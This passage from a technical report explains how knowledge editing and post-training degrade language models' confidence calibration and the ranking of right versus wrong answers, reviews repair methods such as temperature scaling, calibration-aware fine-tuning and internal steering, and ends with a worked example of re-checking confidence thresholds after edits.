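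MEMIT gives stronger evidence that editing has an effect that random damage does not. It raised the model's perplexity only to 11.49 and lowered its MMLU accuracy by 0.0225, but it raised AURC more than the strongest noise did. Anand also compared MEMIT with noise that did slightly more general damage, leaving MMLU accuracy at 0.565. On false claims, MEMIT reduced the spread more than this noise did, by an additional 0.366 of the original value (95% interval 0.276 to 0.452). When the document agreed with the model's memory, there was no clear difference between the two.

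### Why rescaling can't explain the result

For one-token answers, M is the difference between two logits, because the rest of the softmax formula cancels. Dividing all the logits by a temperature divides every M by that temperature. The decisions keep their order, so the AURC stays the same, as it did when the confidences in the ten-answer example changed to 0.95 and 0.7. For longer answers this holds only approximately. Anand also confirmed directly that rescaling M leaves the AURC unchanged, so a smaller spread alone can't account for the rise.

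More errors overall can also raise the AURC. According to Anand, counting errors over all decisions understates the harm roughly threefold, which implies that gentle LoRA raises overall error by about 0.04. If these extra errors were spread evenly over all confidence levels, they would raise the AURC by about the same amount. The rest of the 0.107 increase must come from errors ranking higher in confidence than before.

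A uniform shift in M is harder to rule out. Suppose one decision has log-odds of +9 and another has −1, and editing subtracts 8 from both. They become +1 and −9, so the second now looks more confident. No information has been lost, because adding 8 back would restore the original confidence ranking. Gentle LoRA moved the log-odds towards memory by a median of 8.47, so some of the increase in its AURC could be reversed this way.

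MEMIT's median shift was 1.69 in the opposite direction, which is small compared with the unedited model's standard deviation of about 12, but its AURC still rose by 0.102. A uniform shift is therefore a less plausible explanation for this rise, and the result is better evidence that the model's confidence lost information about which decisions were right.

Anand traced the MEMIT effect by saving the changes to each of the five edited layers and applying subsets of them to the original model. Applying any single layer's change left the spread at 0.97 to 1.03 times its original value. Applying all five reduced it to 0.62 times, and leaving one out brought it back only to between 0.79 and 0.85. The harm comes from the changes acting together, so testing the layers one at a time would miss it.

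Small overlaps between edited and unedited keys may partly explain these results. If each of 1,000 edits moved an unrelated margin by 0.09 in a random direction, the net shift would typically be about 2.8, enough to change many close decisions. But independent random movements should widen the spread of margins, and here it shrank by more than a third.

#### How far the result extends

For gentle LoRA, the AURC also rose by 0.118 when the test facts shared no relation type with the edits, by 0.135 when Anand reworded the questions, and by 0.074 when the data came from ZsRE (only 66 facts). The rise with matched noise was below 0.002 each time.

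On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same 1,000 edits made in three different orders raised the AURC by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047. The smallest rise was more than ten times the largest rise from the noise control. Because the three rises vary threefold, the average size of the effect on Mistral is still uncertain. On Qwen, making the MEMIT edits in two different orders gave much closer results, 0.102 and 0.107.

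### Answering with retrieved documents

Because the log-odds test allows only two answers, Anand also had the models write their own answers using documents from a search system. The collection held a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for each fact, plus 600 unrelated documents. The search ran once, and every model received the same three documents for a given question, so differences in accuracy between models can't come from retrieval.

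The unedited model answered 103 of 174 questions correctly (0.592), compared with 79 (0.454) after MEMIT and 82 (0.471) after gentle LoRA. Accuracy after AlphaEdit was 0.029. The search returned all three competing documents for every question, which makes this a stress test. The loss in accuracy should be smaller in ordinary use, where many searches return no conflicting evidence.

Across five models made with two editing methods, a larger rise in AURC always went with lower retrieval accuracy. This is useful for choosing between edited models, but five is a small sample. Some of the models also differed only in their number of edits, and almost any measure of damage might rank those correctly.

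Predicting which answers would fail worked less well. For gentle LoRA, the log-odds after editing separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.523 for the model's confidence before editing. For MEMIT, the AUROC was 0.513, which is close to chance and worse than the 0.603 from confidence before editing. A developer could use this test to detect that a MEMIT-edited model has become less reliable, but not to identify which of its answers to distrust.

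### General ability as edits accumulate

After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and editing method that Anand tested fell to roughly chance accuracy on MMLU. These were AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral (0.2425) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (0.2125). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and the scores for neighbouring facts looked normal.

The AlphaEdit collapse depended on the order and batch size of the edits. With the same edits in two other orders, accuracy was 0.245 and 0.5175. Making the edits in batches of 200 left it at 0.575, while batches of 50 reduced it to 0.2275. Anand used the published settings for AlphaEdit and MEMIT, except for using 20,000 samples instead of 100,000 to estimate the statistics that protect ordinary knowledge. The smaller sample may have made both methods more destructive.

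Earlier work had found similar collapses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited Llama2-7B one fact at a time and recorded its MMLU accuracy. PMET in the table belongs to the same family of methods as ROME and MEMIT.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| 20 | 0.442 | 0.458 | 0.459 | 0.458 |
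| 50 | 0.270 | 0.457 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.443 | 0.459 | 0.458 |
| 500 | not reported | 0 | 0.456 | 0.458 |
| 1,000 | not reported | 0 | 0.457 | 0.457 |

A score near zero is worse than guessing, because the most damaged models no longer chose an option and instead produced empty replies or strings of repeated characters. An editing method that left one model stable could still damage another. PMET preserved Llama2-7B through 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's score to zero within 20.

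MMLU can miss damage that other tests show. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B had lost only 3% of its original accuracy on MMLU but 32% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where its accuracy fell from 0.144 to 0.099. The unchanged MMLU score after gentle LoRA in Anand's experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model's other abilities were intact.

#### A proposed cause of collapse

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the weight matrices of LLaMA3-8B. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of input-output mappings, each with its own strength. Keeping only the strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's original performance on a set of language tasks. Random changes to the strong mappings did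 much more harm than equally large changes to the weak ones.

They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in rounds of 100. Performance held up for about ten rounds, then fell quickly and was almost gone by the twentieth. Over the same period, the strongest mappings turned away from their original directions. This timing supports the proposed cause, as do the results of their method, REVIVE, which removes the part of each update that affects the strong mappings. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their performance after 10,000 edits, whereas performance was close to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit.

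Papers on other recent editing methods also report much less damage. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only the stored vectors for particular short word sequences and keeps over 96% of the model's average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits. *MetaKE* (2026) reports almost no change in scores over 3,000 edits to LLaMA3. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two older methods cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU accuracy from 70.4% to under 10% within 100 edits, while the new method kept it at 64.9% after 500.

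These results concern task scores, and Anand's gentle LoRA experiment shows that a model can keep its score while its confidence gets worse at ranking its decisions. An editor that preserves general ability may also preserve that ranking, but this needs to be tested separately.

### Why standard edit tests miss the damage

*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) describes the usual scores for knowledge editing. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score makes the same comparison with a reworded prompt. The neighbourhood score, a measure of locality, is the share of related facts that remain unchanged.

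Efficacy counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, however unlikely both are. An edit passes if the new answer has a probability of 0.0002 and the old one 0.0001, even if the model would write something else. A model that assigned probabilities at random would pass about half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT still scored 62% for efficacy on CounterFact after 10,000 edits to LLaMA3, although the model's general abilities had collapsed long before. On ZsRE, its efficacy was 0.08%.

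A high score can also come from an association that the model applies regardless of the question's meaning. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* compared ordinary prompts with negated ones, such as "The Space Needle is not located in the city of". After MEMIT edits, models gave the edit target for 98.0% of ordinary CounterFact prompts and 95.7% of negated ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time under more realistic conditions, compared with the 96.8% reported earlier.

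Locality has the opposite weakness, because an editor that changes nothing gets an excellent score. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the NSE method scored 86% on neighbouring facts but 44% on paraphrases. Adding REVIVE raised its paraphrase score to 92% and lowered its neighbourhood score to 66%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original neighbourhood score was high partly because many edits had failed.

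None of these scores measures whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives its right answer to one question a probability of 0.95 and its wrong answer to another 0.60, and editing swaps the two probabilities. The answers stay the same, so a locality test that compares only answers finds no change. But someone who accepts only answers above 0.90 would now reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

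## Experiments in restoring or replacing the confidence signal

The simplest repair for a model whose confidence no longer matches its accuracy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number. In the earlier example, A is right 60% of the time, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 raises the model's probability for A from 0.60 to 0.917. The logit of A is 0.405 above the logit of B before training and 2.405 above it afterward. Dividing both logits by a temperature of 5.93 returns the difference to 0.405 and the probability of A to 0.60.

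Other questions need other temperatures. If the base model gives its top answer a probability p and is calibrated, training adds (2p − 1)/β to the logit difference. The temperature that undoes this is

$$T(p) = 1 + \frac{2p-1}{\beta\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Base confidence | After training | Temperature needed | Confidence at a temperature of 5.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
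| 0.80 | 0.9994 | 5.33 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 4.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999994 | 3.13 | 0.92 |

In practice, a developer fits the temperature on a mixture of questions. With equal numbers of questions from the 0.60 and 0.90 rows, a temperature of 4.77 gives the lowest logarithmic loss. The resulting confidences are 0.62 and 0.89, which are close enough for most purposes. A single temperature works well when training has shifted the model's confidence in roughly the same way on all the questions.

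Temperature scaling works badly when a model is underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others. Suppose an edited model answers questions with two options. Its confidence is 0.55 on paraphrases of edited facts and 0.90 on an equal number of other questions, and it is right 70% of the time on both. The best single temperature is 2.37, which lowers the confidences to 0.52 and 0.72. The expected calibration error falls from 0.175 to 0.10, but the gap between confidence and accuracy on the paraphrases grows from 0.15 to 0.18.

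A temperature of 0.24 for the edited facts and 2.59 for the rest would correct the confidence of both groups, but the software would have to recognise which questions concern an edited fact. Every answer within a group would still have the same confidence, so the correction wouldn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

### Fitting a temperature on the wrong questions

A fitted temperature also depends on the questions used to fit it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other sets. The calibration data were either questions of the same kind or examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

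The same paper proposes a method called CALM, which fits something like a temperature while it retrains the model. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own multiplier and its own shift, so the adjusted probability of token y is proportional to

$$e^{\,d_y z_y + l_y}$$

where z_y is the token's logit. Ordinary temperature scaling is the case in which every d_y is 1/T and every l_y is zero. CALM works at two levels. At the lower level, it fine-tunes the weights to minimise the logarithmic loss on training examples, given the current multipliers and shifts. At the upper level, it chooses the multipliers and shifts that make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible, measured by their entropy. An exact solution would require second derivatives of the loss for billions of weights, so CALM approximates it with ordinary gradients.

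The table gives the ECE on the multiple-choice test. The last column is the change in accuracy after CALM training on Alpaca. Temperature scaling never changes accuracy.

| Model | No repair | Temperature, Alpaca | Temperature, similar questions | CALM, Alpaca | Accuracy change, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 | −2.4 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 | +0.3 points |
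| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 | −0.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 | −8.2 points |

A temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two of the four models, while one fitted on similar questions brought the ECE below 0.06 for all four. CALM trained on similar questions gave ECEs of 0.175, 0.038, 0.086 and 0.253, but raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Temperature scaling is therefore the better method to try first when labelled questions like the ones users will ask are available. CALM is more useful when they are not.

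CALM lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. Mistral's ECE afterwards was 0.082, so its mean confidence can't have been above 0.60, which means CALM corrected the overconfidence by making the model much less confident. Llama kept more of its accuracy on this test but lost an average of 5.8 points across five other benchmarks. Jin and colleagues also warn that the Llama and Mistral results varied more between repeated runs.

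Raising the entropy of an overconfident model's predictions lowers its confidence towards its accuracy, but the entropy objective doesn't indicate when the two match. Jin and colleagues chose the training settings by searching for the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the starting accuracy, so labelled answers still helped decide where the process stopped. A simpler variant, which alternated the two kinds of update without coupling them, left Mistral with an ECE of 0.092, better than the original model's, even though its accuracy was 25.8%, about the level of guessing.

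The gains were smaller on free-text answers. With confidence measured by agreement between sampled answers, the average ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.085 to 0.067 after training on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but OLMo did not improve.

### Retraining on known answers

Supervised fine-tuning restores a proper loss, and in the matched experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct it repaired most of the damage. Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of it after reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned the model on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy on those mathematics problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Accuracy rose to 94.6% when they instead used the model's own correct solutions, a method called self-distillation that changes the model's style of reasoning less.

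They also tested whether better calibration helps a model decide when to retrieve documents. The model answered TriviaQA questions from memory, judged its own answer, and retrieved documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval only from 25% to 31%, because so many confidences were near 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model retrieved documents for 58% of questions and gained 18.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 19.8 if it had always retrieved.

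The ordering improved less. The fine-tuned model gained 8.3 points by retrieving for 19.4% of questions, while the original gained 7.9 points by retrieving for 21.5%. Most of the practical benefit was that the developer could change how often the model retrieved by moving the threshold. A threshold much closer to 1 might have given finer control over the original model too.

#### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

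Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to versions of the four models that Jin and colleagues later used. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains each model for five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the logarithmic loss on the correct letter. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same sources. A second version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the question. It raises accuracy much further but tends to make the model overconfident, so they added a penalty on calibration error. They sort the questions into bins by confidence and measure the accuracy in each bin, and the penalty pulls the top option's probability towards that accuracy.

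| Model | ECE: start | Temperature | CFT | RCFT | Accuracy: start | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

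CFT did not reduce accuracy. Judges comparing chat replies preferred the CFT model's about as often as the original's, except for OLMo, where they preferred the CFT model's in 62% of comparisons. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions left out of training, CFT clearly beat temperature scaling for OLMo and Mistral. The two were nearly equal for Llama (0.069 and 0.068), and temperature scaling was better for Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033).

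Much of the accuracy gain from RCFT may be specific to the three training datasets. A rise of about 20 points from 3,000 examples is surprising, and the gains on ARC-Challenge were only 2 to 8 points.

Xiao and colleagues attribute RCFT's higher ECE to a critical accuracy above which, they say, perfect calibration is impossible. The definition of confidence ECE sets no such limit. A model that gets 85% of its questions right could give its top option a probability of 0.85 every time, and its ECE would be zero without any change to its answers. The trade-off in their table is better read as a result of this kind of training. Their calibration penalty carries the opposite risk, since a model trained on it alone drifted to guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

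#### A failed replication

The later CALM paper shares several authors with this one and uses CFT as a baseline. On similar questions, it reports an ECE of about 0.24 for CFT on all four models, ten times the 0.024 originally reported for Llama. Three of the four models had a lower ECE with no repair than with CFT.

The two experiments differ in their test questions, the number of training examples (2,000 in the later one) and the settings of the adapters they trained. A likely explanation is that the later runs trained the models harder. CFT raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.0 points in the first paper and by 4.9 to 11.7 points in the second. In both papers, the versions that gained most in accuracy became more overconfident, as one would expect from repeated passes over a small set of examples. Xie and colleagues made far fewer passes over a larger set, so their models had less opportunity to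 memorise it. A developer who uses this repair should monitor calibration on held-out questions throughout training and stop when it begins to worsen.

### Changing what the reward measures

One way to repair the confidence signal during reinforcement learning is to keep the algorithm and change the reward. Li and colleagues compared several training methods on survey questions that people answered differently. They trained one model with GRPO, rewarding it for matching one person's choice. They trained another with a method called PRDO, in which the reward was the logarithmic score of the model's whole distribution over the options. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model's probabilities and the distribution of human answers. A divergence of zero means the two are identical.

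| Survey and starting model | No training | SFT | Log-score reward | Exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.182 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3.5-2B | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.124 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.225 |

The exact-match reward moved every model away from the human distribution, while the log-score reward moved every model towards it and did about as well as SFT. This directly supports the theory that the scoring rule, more than reinforcement learning itself, causes the loss of calibration. But the experiment concerns how people divide on a question, not whether an answer is true.

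For questions with right answers, the corresponding reward is a proper score for the model's stated confidence, so the answer's token probabilities can still sharpen. Li and colleagues cite Damani and colleagues (2026) and Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2026) as examples.

#### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, used no labelled answers at all. For each question, they generated ten replies, each starting with a different one of the ten most likely first tokens. At every token of the final answer, they took the gap between the two highest probabilities, and they averaged these gaps to get a confidence for the reply. Replies with high confidence counted as preferred to those with low confidence, and standard preference training followed. The table gives the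 version that used a separate reward network.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% to 58.6% | 0.429 to 0.419 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4% to 78.1% | 0.208 to 0.184 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% to 88.1% | 0.122 to 0.125 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% to 97.0% | 0.161 to 0.051 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% to 61.1% | 0.251 to 0.196 |

Rewarding confidence improved calibration on ARC Easy because the model had been mostly underconfident. This model was right 97% of the time, so it could be overconfident by at most 0.03, and nearly all of its starting ECE of 0.161 was underconfidence.

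The method has no such mechanism for overconfident models. Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its ECE fell by 0.055, which higher accuracy alone could explain. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy rose by 5.0 points but its ECE fell by only 0.009, so its confidence probably rose nearly as much as its accuracy. The method still did better than ordinary preference training. With a reward network trained on other preference data, Qwen's GSM8K accuracy fell to 46.8% and its ECE rose to 0.512.

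### Adjusting confidence inside the network

Some neurons in a language model do roughly what temperature scaling does. The last step of a transformer normalises the final vector, approximately by dividing it by its length, and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce the logits. This matrix nearly cancels certain directions of the vector, so they have almost no direct effect on any logit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" that write to those directions and affect the output through the normalisation.

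For example, suppose the part of the vector that determines the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5. After normalisation, the first part has length 0.6 instead of 1, so every logit shrinks to 0.6 of its value. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.67 to 0.54, but the ranking stays the same. This is equivalent to a temperature of 1.67, except that the network can vary it from token to token.

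The paper also describes token-frequency neurons, which move a model's output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. A model's predictions tend to resemble those frequencies when it is unsure. These shifts change the probabilities of common tokens relative to rare ones, so unlike a change of temperature, they could change which answer is most likely. The paper's examples include two small base models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M, and don't establish that post-training causes overconfidence by acting on such neurons.

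#### A direction that changes calibration

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) also looked at earlier layers. They multiplied the internal vector after each layer by the unembedding matrix, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy on MMLU questions began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. The ECE rose to a peak around layer 28 and fell again by the last layer, 31, although accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Mistral models showed a similar pattern.

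They then took the change that each of the last three layers makes to the vector, scaled each change to length one, and averaged them:

$$\hat c = \tfrac{1}{3}(c_{29}+c_{30}+c_{31}), \qquad c_i = \frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1}\rVert}$$

where A_i is the vector after layer i. Adding a small multiple of ĉ to the model's internal vectors lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA. It was not confined to the directions that entropy neurons use, so Phi-2 appears to adjust its confidence in more than one way.

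This method did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2, and Joshi and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. They report calibration error and accuracy but not whether right answers became easier to separate from wrong ones. The method adds the same vector for every question, so there is little reason to expect much improvement there.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) shifts a model's internal vectors in a direction learned from right and wrong answers. This improved accuracy and calibration in three models. Combining several layers did not improve results further, which suggests that single layers already hold most of the usable information about correctness. Because CORAL also changes the answers, it is weaker evidence that confidence can be controlled separately from them.

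#### Calibrating one question at a time

Knowledge editing can set confidence directly. Qiu and colleagues developed a method called SoftEdit for questions with several acceptable answers. It changes only the rows of the final matrix that belong to tokens in those answers. It matches the probability of each answer's first token to the share of people who gave that answer, and separately trains the model to produce the rest of each answer. In one test, they chose 2,000 questions that a model already answered acceptably but with the wrong spread of probability across answers. SoftEdit corrected the spread and preserved the accuracy.

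They also tried temperature scaling on the same task, but it did not improve the results. Some questions needed more spread and others less, and the model often ranked the answers in the wrong order. For example, if people favour A over B by 60 to 40 and the model gives B the higher probability, no temperature can put A first.

SoftEdit also changed answers to unrelated questions. The edited models kept their original answer to these only 76% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, 69% for Mistral-7B and 77% for Qwen2.5-7B. The method targets agreement with human answers, so it would calibrate a model to a popular misconception as readily as to a fact.

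Together with Joshi and colleagues' result, this is good evidence that confidence can change while the answers stay the same, both inside the network and at its output. The scale of confidence can therefore be repaired, but of these interventions, only CORAL and retraining on labelled answers supply information about which answers are right.

### Reading confidence from another signal

If the answer's own probability is unreliable, a user can ask the model whether the answer is right and use the normalised probability of "Yes". Xie and colleagues tested this signal on five released chat models:

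| Model | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA with documents | ECE, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.773 | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.787 | 0.859 | 0.835 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.686 | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.801 | 0.814 | 0.831 | 0.231 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.734 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.315 |

The signal ranks answers fairly well, but its values are far too high. Gemma 3 4B got 53% of the TriviaQA questions right without documents, so approving every answer with complete certainty would have given it an ECE of 0.47. Its actual ECE was 0.41. For some models, it is essential to divide the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". With the raw probability of "Yes", Gemma 3 4B's AUROC on these questions was 0.520, hardly better than chance.

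Further training can damage this signal too. On GSM8K, Qwen3 4B's AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 after DPO and rose to 0.897 after SFT that included examples of such judgements. The chat template is also a problem because models are more confident in an answer placed in their own turn.

#### Agreement among samples

Training that changes a model's probabilities also changes how often its sampled replies agree, because the samples are drawn from those probabilities. In the worked example, the trained model writes A in 91.7% of its replies, although A is right 60% of the time. With ten samples per question, all ten are A for 42% of such questions. The measured share for those questions is 1, and no temperature applied afterwards can lower it, so a small sample can make the correction impossible.

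Raising the sampling temperature is not a simple fix for long replies either, because it affects every token and so adds mistakes to the reasoning as well as uncertainty about the answer. It is safer to take more samples at the normal temperature and use labelled questions to measure how often answers are correct at each level of agreement between samples.

Sampled confidence can nevertheless start out fairly well calibrated. Before any repair, the four preference-trained models in Jin and colleagues' study had an ECE between 0.051 and 0.142 using sampled confidence on TriviaQA, compared with 0.058 to 0.335 using option letters on the multiple-choice test. The two tests used different questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the signal.

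#### Stated confidence and internal signals

Asking post-trained models to state their confidence dates back at least to Tian and colleagues (2023), who looked for ways to get calibrated statements from models fine-tuned on human feedback. Xie and colleagues cite that work as evidence that RLHF makes models systematically overconfident. Newer models still have this problem, which also affected stated confidence in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison of six pairs.

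A stated percentage is also easy to change without changing what the model knows. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) raises or lowers a model's stated confidence by adding vectors to its internal activity. It also uses a separate linear probe to test whether that activity predicts how often the model gets a question right over 50 attempts. Such a probe could replace the stated percentage if there are labelled answers to train it.

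*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) derives confidence from how stable a model's internal vectors are under small disturbances. In tests of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and a harder version of it, the method reduced ECE by about 55% and raised AUROC by 6 percentage points compared with the best earlier method. Editing a model or training it further changes the internal vectors, so a developer should retest such a method after any modification and perhaps retrain it.

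### A check before setting a threshold

A confidence threshold chosen before a modification may accept too many wrong answers or reject too many right ones afterwards. To check, a developer needs three held-out sets of questions: the exact edited prompts, paraphrases of them, and questions about facts that nobody edited. For general fine-tuning, the first two sets can be questions like the new training examples and rewordings of those questions. The developer measures signed error, ECE and AURC on each set before and after the change, scoring the edited questions against the old answers before the edit and the new answers after it. If some of the edits may be false, it also helps to score the model's answers to those questions against the facts.

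Suppose each set has 100 questions, and the software has so far accepted any answer with a confidence of at least 0.80. Before the edits, the model was calibrated on all three sets. On untouched questions it gave 60 answers at 0.95, of which 57 were right, and 40 at 0.60, of which 24 were right. On the edited prompts and on their paraphrases it gave 60 answers at 0.90, of which 54 were right, and 40 at 0.60, of which 24 were right. After the edits, the results are:

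| Questions | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts | 0.95 | 100 | 98 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | 50 | 45 |
| Paraphrases | 0.50 | 50 | 30 |
| Untouched | 0.99 | 40 | 36 |
| Untouched | 0.95 | 40 | 30 |
| Untouched | 0.60 | 20 | 14 |

From these counts, the measures before and after are:

| Questions | Accuracy | Signed error | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts | 0.78 to 0.98 | 0 to −0.03 | 0 to 0.03 | 0.148 to 0.020 |
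| Paraphrases | 0.78 to 0.75 | 0 to −0.15 | 0 to 0.15 | 0.148 to 0.175 |
| Untouched | 0.81 to 0.80 | 0 to +0.10 | 0 to 0.14 | 0.106 to 0.150 |

Accuracy on untouched questions fell by only one point, but the old threshold now accepts 80 answers with 14 errors (17.5%), compared with 60 answers and 3 errors (5%) before the edits. On paraphrases, the same threshold accepts no answers, although the answers with a confidence of 0.70 are right 90% of the time.

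If the developer wants at most 10% errors among accepted answers, the new threshold should be 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.99 for untouched questions. The first change recovers 50 good answers. The second restores the error limit, but the software now answers only 40 untouched questions, where it used to answer 60 with fewer errors. No threshold or temperature can recover the lost answers, because right and wrong answers are now more mixed at each level of confidence. The rise in AURC indicates this loss.

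Pooling the three sets would hide the problem, because most questions in real use will concern facts that nobody edited. On the pooled sets, a single threshold of 0.70 accepts 230 of the 300 answers, of which 21 (9.1%) are wrong, and this meets the target. But if 1,000 questions from users consist of 900 about unedited facts, 50 edited prompts and 50 paraphrases, the same threshold accepts about 795 answers, of which about 130 (16%) are wrong.

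A real check needs more questions than this. With 36 right answers out of 40, the true error rate could plausibly be from 4% to 23%. About 400 accepted answers in each set would narrow that to roughly 3 percentage points either way. The developer should also choose the threshold on half of the questions and measure its error rate on the other half, since a threshold usually performs better on the questions used to choose it.
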